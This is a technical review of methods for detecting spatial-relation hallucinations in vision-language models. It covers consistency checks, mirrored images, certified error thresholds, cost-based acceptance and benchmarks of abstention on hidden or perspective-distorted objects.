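For InternVL and LLaVA, a fit that uses the model's confidence and its answer achieves 79 to 98% of the reduction in false affirmations that RECAP's evidence score does. Its share of the accuracy gain is smaller, especially for LLaVA on VSR, where it is about a third. It doesn't require asking about the opposite relation, so it is a sensible method to try before RECAP.

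On What'sUp, the fitted methods clearly outperform the fixed formula for Qwen. About 98% of Qwen's "no" answers are right, compared with 54% of its "yes" answers, and a regression fitted to a few hundred labelled statements can assign higher confidence to "no" answers. This difference in accuracy partly reflects how many of the test set's statements are false. A fixed formula can't use the difference, but it also doesn't depend on the difference holding in new data.

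Telling the model to check both directions before it answers is a poor substitute for asking separate questions. Liu and colleagues tried a prompt that has Qwen consider the relation from each object to the other, then scored each original answer by how strongly Qwen supported it. The prompt changed 19.9% of the answers on VSR, but the original answer was wrong in only 32.3% of those cases. The score detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 56.5, compared with 69.9 for plain confidence.

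### Other images and other relations

To test the method on new images, the researchers chose the mode for each model using only VSR and What'sUp, then applied it to GSR-Bench. At 80% coverage, the hallucination AUROC rose from 81.0 to 94.9 for Qwen, from 54.1 to 91.8 for InternVL and from 64.2 to 93.0 for LLaVA. The share of false statements that the models affirmed fell by 1.9, 24.0 and 17.7 points respectively. The ranking therefore transfers to new images, but the acceptance threshold transfers less well. GSR-Bench is also a favourable test, because about three quarters of its statements concern left and right.

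Depth relations are harder to handle. On What'sUp, replacing confidence with RECAP's evidence score raises the share of accepted false depth statements that Qwen affirms from 16.5% to 27.3%. The score improves the ranking for InternVL and LLaVA, but InternVL still affirms 94.0% of those statements and LLaVA 74.7%. Switching back to confidence on unclear depth questions nearly restores Qwen's result but worsens the ranking for the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to viewpoint, hidden objects and differences in scale.

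The table also relies on incompatible relations never both being true, but VSR's labels allow one object to be both left and right of another, depending on whose point of view is used. A model that detects both relations would get a low RECAP score for a correct "yes". This may help explain why the evidence score is worse than confidence at identifying Qwen's false affirmations of left/right statements on VSR (AUROC 65.9 vs. 78.0) but much better on What'sUp (90.6 vs. 70.4), where directions are always from the viewer's point of view.

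The table has no entry for many relations, so it doesn't cover 946 of the 2,195 statements in VSR's test split. RECAP can fall back on confidence for those statements. Over the whole split, this combination lowers the share of false statements the models affirm by 1.4 points for Qwen, 8.1 for InternVL and 9.7 for LLaVA.

Adding more incompatible pairs can help a great deal when the user knows which relations exclude one another. In each What'sUp set only one of four relations holds, so "on" and "left of" are incompatible there even though they aren't opposites. Liu and colleagues generated new pairs from these answer options and kept the ones that worked on labelled examples. The AUROC for detecting Qwen's hallucinations on What'sUp rose from 76.7 to 99.4. Such pairs are less safe in ordinary photographs, where a cat can be on a sofa and left of its centre.

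### Mirroring the image

BCEA's test for left and right changes the picture and keeps the statement. Xu and colleagues ask the model "What is in this image?" and measure how probable a given claim would be as the reply. Let ℓ be the average log probability of the claim's tokens. They compare two scores:

blank-image score = ℓ(original image) − ℓ(black image)

flip score = ℓ(original image) − ℓ(mirrored image)

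The blank-image score works for claims that an object is present, because a true claim becomes much less probable without the image. It fails for "The ball is left of the person", because blanking the image removes both objects and lowers the probability of "left" and "right" about equally. Mirroring the image keeps the objects but reverses which left/right claims are true. In one published example, the correct claim has a flip score of 0.14 and the reversed claim has −0.14.

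The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B on 996 claims about COCO photographs, half of them true. The AUROC for separating true claims from false ones was 0.567 for the claim's probability alone, 0.574 for the blank-image score and 0.765 for the flip score. The object pairs were fairly easy, since each consisted of the two largest objects of different kinds, with centres more than a quarter of the image width apart.

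Turning the image upside down does not help identify reliable answers about "above" and "below", with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that a useful change must reverse the truth of the claim and leave an image the model can still interpret. A mirrored photograph of a kitchen still looks like an ordinary photograph, unlike one turned upside down.

For Qwen3-VL, Xu and colleagues report only the blank-image score on relations, 0.50. Liu and colleagues adapted the flip score to Qwen3-VL-8B's yes/no answers about left and right and compared it with their own method, RECAP. On What'sUp, the flip score's AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 76.9, compared with 70.4 for confidence and 86.6 for RECAP with the veto. On VSR, it was 69.3, well below confidence at 78.0 and RECAP at 78.1.

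The comparison on What'sUp disadvantages the mirror test. The adapted score treats a "no" to "left" as a claim that the object is on the right. But every What'sUp picture has both a "left" and a "right" statement, and in half the pictures one object is on, under, in front of or behind the other. In those pictures, both statements are false and stay false when the image is mirrored, so mirroring gives little information. The test in BCEA included only object pairs that were clearly separated horizontally.

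Mirroring also fails with models that only score how well a caption fits an image. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten CLIP-type models by checking whether they scored a left/right caption as a better fit for a photograph than for its mirror image. One model scored the original photograph higher 63.1% of the time with the correct caption, but also 62.1% of the time with the opposite caption, so its scores mostly reflected a bias toward unmirrored photographs. After correction for this bias, all ten models performed at chance. A flip score needs the same control with the opposite statement.

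### How many errors the mirror exposes

A simpler version of the mirror test needs no probabilities. The user asks the model whether one object is left or right of another, repeats the question with the image mirrored, and rejects the answer if it stays the same. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on the original and mirrored images for 383 such questions from CV-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its published figures are enough to calculate how the mirror test would have performed as a filter, although the paper didn't use it as one.

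| Model | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Unchanged answers (%) | Errors rejected | Accuracy of remaining answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.1 | 46.0 | 82 of 103 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.1 | 8.6 | 15 of 38 | 93.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 72.1 | 19.8 | 44 of 107 | 79.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.2 | 8.6 | 11 of 26 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.2 | 6.3 | 11 of 26 | 95.8 |

The test works best for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers "left" to 71% of the questions and often does so for both images. It would reject 80% of that model's errors, but also 94 right answers. For the other four models it would reject only about 40% of the errors. In the remaining errors, the answer changes when the image is mirrored but is wrong both times.

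### Errors that pass both tests

A model that consistently makes the same mistake can pass both tests. In the earlier example, a woman faces the camera with a cup in her left hand. A model that always uses the viewer's directions will say that the cup is on her right and deny that it is on her left, so its wrong answer gets a high RECAP score. When the image is mirrored, the model switches sides as it should, so the flip score is high too.

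Reversing the objects in the question can catch mistakes that mirroring the image misses. Suppose a cup and a plate are both in the left half of a picture, and the model's answer depends on which half an object is in rather than how the two are arranged. It answers that the cup is left of the plate and, when the question is reversed, that the plate is left of the cup. These answers can't both be correct, but the model still passes the mirror test because mirroring the picture changes both to "right".

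Such contradictions are common. In most of the remaining errors that Cui and colleagues examined, the model gives the same relation whichever object the question asks about. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, warn that high accuracy can hide inconsistent answers when objects change places or the question reverses their roles. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) uses mirrored images, opposite relations and reversed objects during training, as a consistency signal that doesn't require labelled answers.

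RECAP uses the same model for the answer and the checks, which is an obvious weakness, but using another model for the checks did worse. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen's margins to check the other models' answers on What'sUp, the hallucination AUROC was 85.4 for InternVL and 79.0 for LLaVA, compared with over 90 when each checked itself. A model's own margins show where its answers conflict, which a more accurate model's margins may not show. Still, someone who can also run Qwen would probably do better to use its answers.

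### Cost, and correcting answers instead of rejecting them

RECAP needs the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text. It uses an average of 4.8 to 5.0 likelihood calls per answer, compared with two for plain confidence. These counts treat "yes" and "no" as separate calls, so a system that reads both probabilities at once would need about half as many.

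Accepting the most confident 60% of answers and checking only the rest reduces the average to about 3.2 calls. For LLaVA on What'sUp, accuracy at 80% coverage falls from 58.7 to 56.2%, which keeps most of the gain. For Qwen, it falls from 85.1 to 82.6%, about the same accuracy as with plain confidence.

The same extra questions can sometimes correct an answer. In What'sUp, exactly one of four relations is true, so a system can answer yes to the relation with the highest margin and no to the other three. All four answers are then correct if it chose the right relation, and two are if it didn't. InternVL chooses correctly 65.0% of the time, so its yes/no accuracy would be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 82.5% without rejecting anything. Its original answers are 41.0% correct, and RECAP reaches 51.4% after rejecting a fifth of them. The correction works only if the user knows that exactly one option must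 be true, which is often the case when a robot has to decide whether a clearly separated object is on its left or its right.

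## Choosing which answers to accept

Users need a confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept and which to refer to a person, and the right threshold depends on what they want to control.

| How to set the threshold | What the user gets | Labels needed | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise Youden's index | The widest gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted | Yes | Comparing scores before costs are known |
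| Accept a chosen share of answers | A predictable number of referrals | No | Reviewing time is limited |
| Certify a maximum selective risk | A limit on the error rate among accepted answers, with a stated assurance | Yes, often many hundreds | Wrong answers are costly |

### Youden's index

Youden's index is

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

The threshold to use is the one that gives the largest J on labelled examples. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) applies J to text-similarity scores and cites its equal treatment of both classes as the reason.

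Weighting the two error rates equally is an odd policy for accepting answers, though. Lowering the threshold raises J only if the newly accepted answers include a larger share of all the right answers than of all the wrong ones. If the chance of being right rises with confidence, J is highest with the cutoff where that chance equals the model's overall accuracy. That cutoff would refer an answer with a 90% chance of being right if the model is right 95% of the time, but would accept one with a 45% chance from InternVL on What'sUp, where its accuracy is 41%.

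The rule also gives no control over coverage or risk. In the study by Imran and Lee, it accepted about 17% of BLIP-2's answers, with an error rate of 23%, and 63% of CLIP's, with an error rate of 39%.

### Accepting a chosen share of answers

To accept 80% of answers, a team can set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the confidence scores for a sample of typical questions. This requires no labels and suits a team that can review only 200 of every 1,000 answers, but it doesn't show how many of the other 800 are wrong. For InternVL on What'sUp, about half of the accepted answers were wrong, even with RECAP.

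When the threshold is set on a small sample, the share of new answers it accepts can differ from the share chosen. When Liu and colleagues used 1% of their data, about a dozen statements for VSR, the coverage on new statements varied with a standard deviation of 5.4 to 13.8 points. With 20% of the data, the standard deviation fell to between 1.4 and 3.0 points. Ties can also make the chosen share impossible to reach. For example, if half of the answers have a stated confidence of exactly 0.9, a threshold must accept or reject all of them together.

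### Certifying a maximum risk

Choosing the lowest threshold at which the error rate on labelled examples meets the target can still let through too many errors on new examples. The measured error rate is only an estimate, and if 5 of 100 accepted examples are wrong, the true rate could easily be 9%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest that passes increases the risk, because it favours thresholds that passed by luck. Xu and colleagues tested this approach on claims about which objects a photograph shows, and the error rate on new claims exceeded the target in about half of their trials.

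The certified rule replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. Let α be the highest acceptable risk and δ the acceptable chance of certifying a threshold whose true risk is above α. For 90% assurance, δ is 0.1. The steps are:

1. Fix a list of M thresholds before looking at the labelled examples.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted examples, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound U, using δ/M in place of δ.
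4. Use the lowest threshold with U no higher than α. If there is none, refer every answer.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of exactly δ. With no errors, that condition is (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For one fixed threshold and δ = 0.1, it takes at least 45 accepted examples, all without error, to certify a risk of 5%. The upper bound on the risk is 5.1% with 44 such examples and 4.99% with 45.

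Dividing δ by M is the Bonferroni correction. Each threshold with a true risk above α could pass its test by luck, and the probability that at least one does is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities. With twenty thresholds, limiting each test's probability of wrongly passing a threshold to 0.005 keeps the total at or below 0.1. This stricter limit requires a larger sample. The table gives the number of accepted examples needed to certify 5% risk at 90% assurance.

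| Errors among the accepted examples | One fixed threshold | Twenty thresholds tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 104 |
| 1 | 77 | 146 |
| 2 | 105 | 182 |

These numbers count accepted examples only. If a strict threshold accepts one answer in five, 104 accepted examples require about 520 labelled ones. The numbers are also minimums, because a system with a true error rate of 2% would get through 104 examples without an error only about 12% of the time. Choosing the threshold on one half of the labelled examples and certifying it on the other half requires fewer labels. Only one threshold is then tested on the second half, so 45 accepted examples without an error are enough there.

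The bound assumes that the examples are independent and resemble the questions the system will receive. Several statements about one photograph are not independent, so Xu and colleagues keep one claim per image for their certified results. The equivalent on What'sUp would be keeping one statement from each set of four photographs.

A certificate also covers only the average over accepted answers. Suppose 90 of 100 accepted answers concern left and right, with an error rate of 1%, and 10 concern depth, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 4.9%, so the threshold meets a 5% limit even though the depth answers are nearly useless. A user who cares about depth needs a separate certificate based on enough depth examples.

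### What the guarantee cost in BCEA

Xu and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how many claims are refused under such a guarantee. Their method, BCEA, was tested by applying the blank-image score to LLaVA-1.5-7B on claims such as "there is a kite". On 1,440 claims, half of them true, the filter refused 82% when the error rate was limited to 5%, and 60% when the limit was 20%.

Those figures do not account for sampling error. For the certified results, the researchers used 3,000 claims, set the threshold on a random half, measured the error rate on the other half, and repeated this 300 times. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of claims accepted, followed by the percentage of trials in which the measured error rate exceeded the limit. A crop is an enlarged part of the image that the model examines as a second look.

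| Rule | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second look, certified | 14 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Crops for every claim, certified | 7 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 41 / 0 |
| Crops for borderline claims, certified | 6 / 0 | 32 / 0 | 42 / 0 |
| Crops, upper bound without the correction | 32 / 21 | 43 / 11 | 52 / 16 |
| Crops, observed error rate | 37 / 55 | 45 / 47 | 55 / 48 |
| Crops, old threshold | 47 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 80 / 100 |

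The certified rules never exceeded the limit in the 300 trials, which suggests that they are stricter than they need to be. The reason is that Xu and colleagues tried 17 thresholds, so a threshold that accepts 200 labelled claims can pass the 5% test only if at most two of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 1%. But the trials reuse the same claims, so they are weaker evidence than 300 separate experiments would be.

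With fewer labelled claims, the guarantee can leave almost nothing to accept. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on four models with about 500 claims each, using half for calibration. Without a second look, certified coverage at the 10% limit was zero to two decimal places for all four models. Raising the assurance has a smaller effect on coverage. In a version of BCEA that chooses its crops with CLIP, going from 90% to 99% assurance reduced certified coverage from 23% to 19% at the 10% limit and left it at 41% at the 20% limit.

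### Looking again at the image

Refusing a claim is unnecessary if a closer look would settle it. BCEA therefore scores the full image and five overlapping crops, one at each corner and one in the centre, and keeps the highest score. A small kite that barely affects the score in the full photograph may affect it strongly in a crop.

The second look can raise a score but never lower it. With the old threshold, the system therefore accepts everything it accepted before, plus some new claims that nobody has tested. If w is the share of accepted claims that are new,

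new risk = (1 − w) · old risk + w · error rate among the new claims

Suppose the old threshold accepted 100 claims, 4 of them wrong, and using crops lets 60 more pass, 15 of them wrong. The risk rises from 4% to 12% (19 of 160). Crops can also raise the scores of absent objects, for example when part of another object resembles them. In the experiment, keeping the old threshold pushed the risk over the limit in every trial.

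Running the labelled claims through the same crops and setting a new threshold on the final scores restores the guarantee. In the published examples for a 10% limit, the threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.49. A true claim about a kite scored 0.08 before the second look, which is below the old threshold, and 1.30 after it, which is above the new one, so the system first rejects the claim and then accepts it.

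The rule for when to look again must also be fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues use numerical limits, such as a second look for any score between −1 and 1. If the limits were instead taken from the calibration scores, for example as the middle third, the treatment of each labelled claim would depend on the other claims, and the proof would no longer hold. Several fixed ranges can still be compared if the correction for multiple tests counts them all. Xu and colleagues compared seven ranges with 17 thresholds each, for a total of 119 tests.

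Rechecking borderline claims with image crops raised certified coverage from 23% to 32% at the 10% limit and took about two extra model runs per claim. At the 5% limit, coverage fell from 14% to 6%, but this drop is due to the correction for the extra tests. With a correction of the same size, the filter without crops accepts only 4%. Using crops for every claim did not help at the 10% limit because it also raised the scores of many false claims.

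### No certified coverage for left and right

All of BCEA's certified results concern whether an object is present, including those on captions LLaVA wrote, from which the researchers extracted only the objects mentioned. For left and right, they report only the flip score's AUROC of 0.765. One published example marks a left/right claim as accepted but gives no calibrated threshold for it. The proof would also apply to the flip score, but the researchers report no experiment that uses it to certify left/right claims.

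A rough calculation suggests that coverage would be low. If the flip scores of true and false claims followed two normal distributions with equal spread, a filter could accept about 24% of claims at 20% risk, 6% at 10% and 1% at 5%, before allowing for sampling error. This assumption may be too pessimistic, because it predicts 8% coverage for the object claims at 5% risk, while the observed figure was 18%. For "above" and "below", counting and relative size, Xu and colleagues found scores close to chance and say that coverage falls to zero.

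### When the images change

A threshold carries over to new images only if the scores mean the same thing there. Liu and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds that accepted 80% of answers on VSR and What'sUp, then applying them unchanged to GSR-Bench. With plain confidence, InternVL's threshold accepted only 44.7% of answers, so a team that had planned to review 200 answers in 1,000 would have received about 550. With RECAP's score, the threshold accepted 86.0% for InternVL and 74.6% for Qwen.

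With the extra answers included, InternVL affirmed 29.9% of the accepted false statements, compared with 23.1% when the researchers reset the threshold to accept exactly 80% of GSR-Bench. The choice of calibration sample doesn't explain the shift in coverage, which varied by only 0.7 points (standard deviation) across 20 samples.

A change in the mix of questions can have the same effect within one test set. Liu and colleagues also set thresholds on What'sUp with one kind of relation left out, then applied them to questions about that relation. Qwen's confidence threshold, again meant to accept 80%, accepted 89.9% of the left/right answers and 52.2% of the depth answers.

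Drift does not always raise the error rate. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames each and then with 6. A threshold on stated confidence gave an error rate of about 9% both times, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise missing evidence, since its median confidence stayed at 0.9, but at this threshold using fewer frames reduced coverage without raising the error rate.

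Changes in coverage show up in the share of answers the system accepts, and resetting the threshold to correct them takes only new scores. Detecting a change in risk requires labeling new answers. Liu and colleagues say that RECAP is not a safety certificate and needs recalibration whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of image changes. A certified threshold also needs recalibration after such changes, because its guarantee covers only cases like those in the calibration set.

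### Setting the target from costs

The target risk should come from what mistakes and referrals cost. Let W be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, H the cost of referring an answer to a person, and p the chance that the answer is right. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so it is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 − H/W

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of acceptance cutoff to work by Chow in 1970. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as referring the question to a reviewer, the system should accept only answers with more than a 90% chance of being right. If the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, the cutoff falls to 88%, because a referred question may still be answered wrongly.

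The rule needs calibrated probabilities. With a score that only ranks answers, one can compute the average cost per question at each threshold on labelled examples:

cost = W · coverage · selective risk + H · (1 − coverage)

The table does this for Qwen3-VL-8B on What'sUp, with RECAP's score and a referral as the unit of cost.

| Policy | A wrong answer costs 3 | A wrong answer costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
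| Accept every answer | 0.65 | 2.17 |
| Accept 80% | 0.54 | 1.34 |
| Refer every answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a wrong answer costs 3 times as much as a referral, accepting 80% of answers has the lowest cost of these policies. If it costs 10 times as much, referring every answer is better than accepting 80%, because 14% of the accepted answers are wrong. Accepting some answers costs less than referring them all only if the selective risk (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is below H/W, the cost of a referral divided by the cost of a wrong answer, which is 10% in this case. A stricter threshold might bring the risk below 10%.

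The harm from a mistake can also depend on the answer. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, asked two VLMs whether a worker was in danger from an excavator. A wrong "safe" could lead to a death, while a wrong "hazard" interrupts work, so each answer needs its own threshold. The models reported a hazard in 74% and 100% of the scenes where the worker stood well clear, though they usually gave a higher hazard score when the worker was close. At the same rate of detected hazards, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representation of the worker's position reduced false alarms more than moving the threshold did.

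The highest risk worth certifying is H/W, where H is the cost of referring an answer to a person and W is the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs twenty times as much as a referral, that limit is 5%. If no threshold can be certified at that limit, the user can label more examples, find a score that ranks answers better, or keep referring every answer to a person.

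## Images that do not settle the question

Some spatial questions should go to a person however confident the model is, because the image doesn't settle them. If a wardrobe completely hides a mirror, no model can tell from the image where the mirror is. An image can also show both objects clearly and still mislead, as when the smaller of two paintings looks larger because it is nearer to the camera. These cases differ from ordinary model errors. If a cat sits in plain view to the left of a laptop and the model answers "right", it has misread the image, and a better model could answer correctly from the same image.

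Ordinary test sets provide little evidence about the last two cases. VSR contains only images in which both objects are fairly large, so a threshold certified on VSR is not guaranteed to hold for hidden objects. The most direct test is SpatialUncertain, a benchmark that *Seeing Isn't Knowing* introduced in May 2026.

### How SpatialUncertain hides and distorts the evidence

The researchers generated 240 furnished rooms in software, so they know the true size and position of every object. To hide an object, they put another one between it and the camera. They then render the view with and without the blocking object and compute

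visibility = (target pixels with the blocking object) / (target pixels without it)

If a mirror covers 20,000 pixels without the wardrobe in the scene and 600 with it, its visibility is 3%. The benchmark treats a target as fully hidden if its visibility is below 5% and as partly hidden otherwise.

The 5,928 occlusion questions ask whether the target is visible, where it is relative to another object, which object is nearer, or which is larger. When the target is fully hidden, the first question still has an answer, but the right response to the other three is "Cannot determine", one of the listed options. These cases make up 22% of the questions. For partly hidden targets, human reviewers removed any question they couldn't answer reliably from the image.

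The perspective questions compare two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs on the floor or two paintings on the wall. One view shows both from about the same distance, and another moves the camera towards one of them. An object that faces the camera covers a length in the image of

pixels = f · size / distance

where f is a constant of the camera. For objects of unequal size, the researchers measure how misleading the view is by

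apparent-size ratio = (pixels of the smaller object) / (pixels of the larger object)

If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, a painting 60 cm wide at a distance of 2 m is 300 pixels wide in the image, and one 80 cm wide at 4 m is 200 pixels wide. The ratio of the smaller painting's width in pixels to the larger one's is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 means that the smaller object looks larger. Other pairs are identical objects that look unequal. In total, 627 questions are about physical size and have an image that suggests the wrong answer.

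### Answers about hidden objects

The table gives the results for all eight models in per cent. The last three columns show the shares of answers to the 627 conflict questions that match the physical sizes, are abstentions, or match the apparent sizes. The rest are other wrong answers.

| Model | Right on answerable occlusion questions | Abstained when the target was hidden | Conflict: physical size | Conflict: abstained | Conflict: apparent size |
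|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 42.0 | 3.8 | 27.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0 | 45.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 55.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | 8.3 | 29.0 | 0.8 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 26.6 | 8.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 4.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 22.6 | 6.2 | 68.4 |

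Random guessing would pick "Cannot determine" for 23.3% of the questions about hidden targets. InternVL3-8B, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 abstained less often than that. GPT-4o abstained most often, but it was the least accurate on answerable questions.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* concludes that models often improve their abstention by becoming more cautious about everything. This can be checked using the paper's figures for the share of each model's abstentions that were justified. GPT-4o abstained on about 25% of the answerable questions, Gemini-3.0-Flash on 9% and GPT-5-mini on 1.4%. The conclusion fits GPT-4o fairly well but underrates Gemini-3.0-Flash, which was nearly six times as likely to abstain when the target was hidden as when the question was answerable. Gemini-3.0-Flash still gave an unsupported answer to almost half of the questions about hidden targets.

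GPT-4o's result also changed the most between versions. The project page for *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, which has the first version's figures, lists GPT-4o's rate of correct abstention as 32.8%, about half the current figure. No other model's rate changed by more than 7.3 points.

The models generally do well when asked whether the target is visible, so they often have the information they need to abstain, but they don't use it when asked where the target is. Given a sample of the questions without any image, Gemini-2.5-Flash chose "Cannot determine" for only 49.3% of those about hidden targets, compared with 56.0% when it had the image. Asking first, as a separate question, whether each object is visible would be an easy safeguard.

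### Apparent and physical size

Seven of the eight models followed apparent size in more than half of the conflicts, and did so more often as the apparent-size ratio grew. GPT-4o was the exception, mainly because it often abstained.

The views with objects at equal distances help to separate this fault from ordinary misreading. Six models got between 65.7 and 70.8% of those questions right, so they could usually compare the objects when neither was closer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 19.9% right and GPT-4o 34.4%. These two models' errors in the conflict views can't all be due to perspective, because they also often failed when the distances were equal.

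Photographs of real rooms and household objects gave a similar result. The researchers collected 35 pairs of objects, leaving out those that looked like matching sets, and captured images of each pair from two positions, one nearer to each object. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself about which object was larger on 30 pairs and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 23. In each contradiction, the model chose the object that looked larger in each view. An object's size doesn't depend on where the camera is, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong, and this is clear without measuring the objects. The sample is small, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to computer-generated rooms.

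An obvious objection is that a single image can sometimes be enough to recover the physical sizes, so a model that abstains may be giving up too easily. Suppose that the camera is level and two chairs stand on the same flat floor. The horizon then marks the camera's height at every distance, so

chair height = camera height · (pixels from base to top) / (pixels from base to horizon)

If the nearer chair is 140 pixels tall and its base is 200 pixels below the horizon, its height is 0.7 times the camera's height above the ground. If the farther chair is 80 pixels tall and its base is 100 pixels below the horizon, its height is 0.8 times the camera's. The image therefore contains enough information to show that the farther chair is taller, even though it looks much smaller.

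The objection applies to some pairs more than others. Most of the pairs hang on walls, where the floor formula doesn't help, though the lines of a shared wall may. But more than half of the pairs are identical objects, and a viewer who recognises the same chair twice can reasonably answer "the same size". Abstaining on a conflict question is therefore safe, but not always the best response.

The scoring in the paper's latest version reflects this point: it counts an answer that matches the physical sizes as right and reports abstentions separately. The first version counted only abstention as right, which is why its abstract gives accuracies below 10% under perspective and the current table doesn't. For someone deciding which answers to accept, the last column of the table matters most, because following apparent size is wrong whether or not the image contains enough information to answer.

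### Prompts, training and extra evidence

The simplest remedy is a prompt that makes the model check whether there is enough visible evidence and whether the viewpoint could be misleading before it answers. For GPT-5-mini, this raised correct abstention on hidden targets from 8.4 to 30.4% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2 to 54.7%. If an unsupported answer and a lost right answer are equally bad, the prompt is worthwhile only when more than about a third of the questions are unanswerable. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, which gained 3.3 points and lost 6.4, that share would have to exceed about two thirds. The prompt makes more sense when wrong answers do much more harm than referrals.

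Fine-tuning achieved more. After training on SpatialUncertain's question types, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 53.1% to 74.6% on answerable occlusion questions and from 69.3% to 94.7% on unanswerable ones. The untrained model's figures differ from those in the table because this test used a separate set of questions, held out from training. On conflict questions, the share of answers that followed apparent size fell from 58.6% to zero, but the model had mostly learned to abstain. It abstained on 86.2% of these questions and gave the correct physical relation on only 13.8%. The published percentages for conflict questions all correspond to whole numbers out of 29, so this part of the test may have had as few as 29 questions.

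The researchers also gave Gemini-2.5-Flash more evidence about 209 pairs of wall-mounted objects in which the smaller one looked larger. With the misleading image alone, it correctly identified the larger object in 25% of cases and chose the one that looked larger in 57%. Adding a view taken at an equal distance from both objects raised correct answers to 51%. Adding a depth map, which colours each point by its distance from the camera, raised them only to 33%, and the model chose the larger-looking object more often, in 65% of cases. Stating the true distances in words mainly made the model's answers uncertain.

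The depth map was a weak test of whether depth data can help, because its colours were scaled separately for each image. They showed which object was farther away but not how many times farther, which the model needed to know to compare sizes. The stated distances are a fairer test. In the earlier example, multiplying 300 pixels by 2 m and 200 pixels by 4 m gives 600 and 800, which ranks the paintings correctly by size if they face the camera. A model that has both distances and still can't answer has failed to combine the evidence, at least in simple cases like this one. With another view, the model doesn't need that calculation, but it still got only about half of the answers right.

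To get a better view, the model must also detect that it needs one. Shown five views and asked which would best support a size comparison, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini 53.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. In a harder version, the model starts with the misleading view and can choose another only if it abstains from answering. It scores a point for a right answer about physical size, or for abstaining and then choosing the right view. GPT-5.4 scored 28.5%.

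Most of that drop occurs because GPT-5.4 rarely abstains. It answered 15.6% of the questions correctly from the misleading view, so the other 12.9 points of its score must have come from choosing a view after abstaining. It abstained in only 16.7% of cases, so it chose the right view in roughly three quarters of them. The same calculation isn't possible for InternVL3-8B or Qwen2.5-VL-32B because their published scores of 0 and 3.8% are lower than the share of questions they answered correctly at the first step, which is impossible under the stated scoring rule.

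### Abstention without a prompt to abstain

SpatialUncertain may make the models look better than they are, because its instructions tell them when to choose "Cannot determine". He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested the models without that option. They wrote a benchmark of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs and used 300 of them in the test. Half of the 300 are unanswerable, and 48 concern position or orientation. A filter removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable.

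Given only the image and the question, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models on 16.3%. When asked instead whether a viewer could reliably answer the question, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. These averages cover all four kinds of question in the set, including counting, so the rates for questions about position alone may differ.

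Asking a model whether a question is answerable is therefore a useful separate check, but it also rejects many answerable questions. The closed models classified only 68.4% of the answerable questions as answerable. If 20 out of 100 questions were unanswerable, the check would accept about 55 of the 80 answerable questions and only one of the 20 unanswerable ones.

The hidden states also contain information about whether a question is answerable. He and Chen computed a simple score from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hidden states before it began to answer, and the score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. Misleading views may be harder to handle this way. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, similar classifiers trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hidden states easily identified which object looked larger but did little better than chance at identifying which one was actually larger.

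He and Chen trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to use its hidden states to decide whether to answer before writing anything else. This raised the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain from 56.7% to 86.3% on their own test set, whose questions were similar to the training questions, but only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench, an older collection of unanswerable questions. Someone who trains a model to abstain should therefore test it on images from the place where it will be used.

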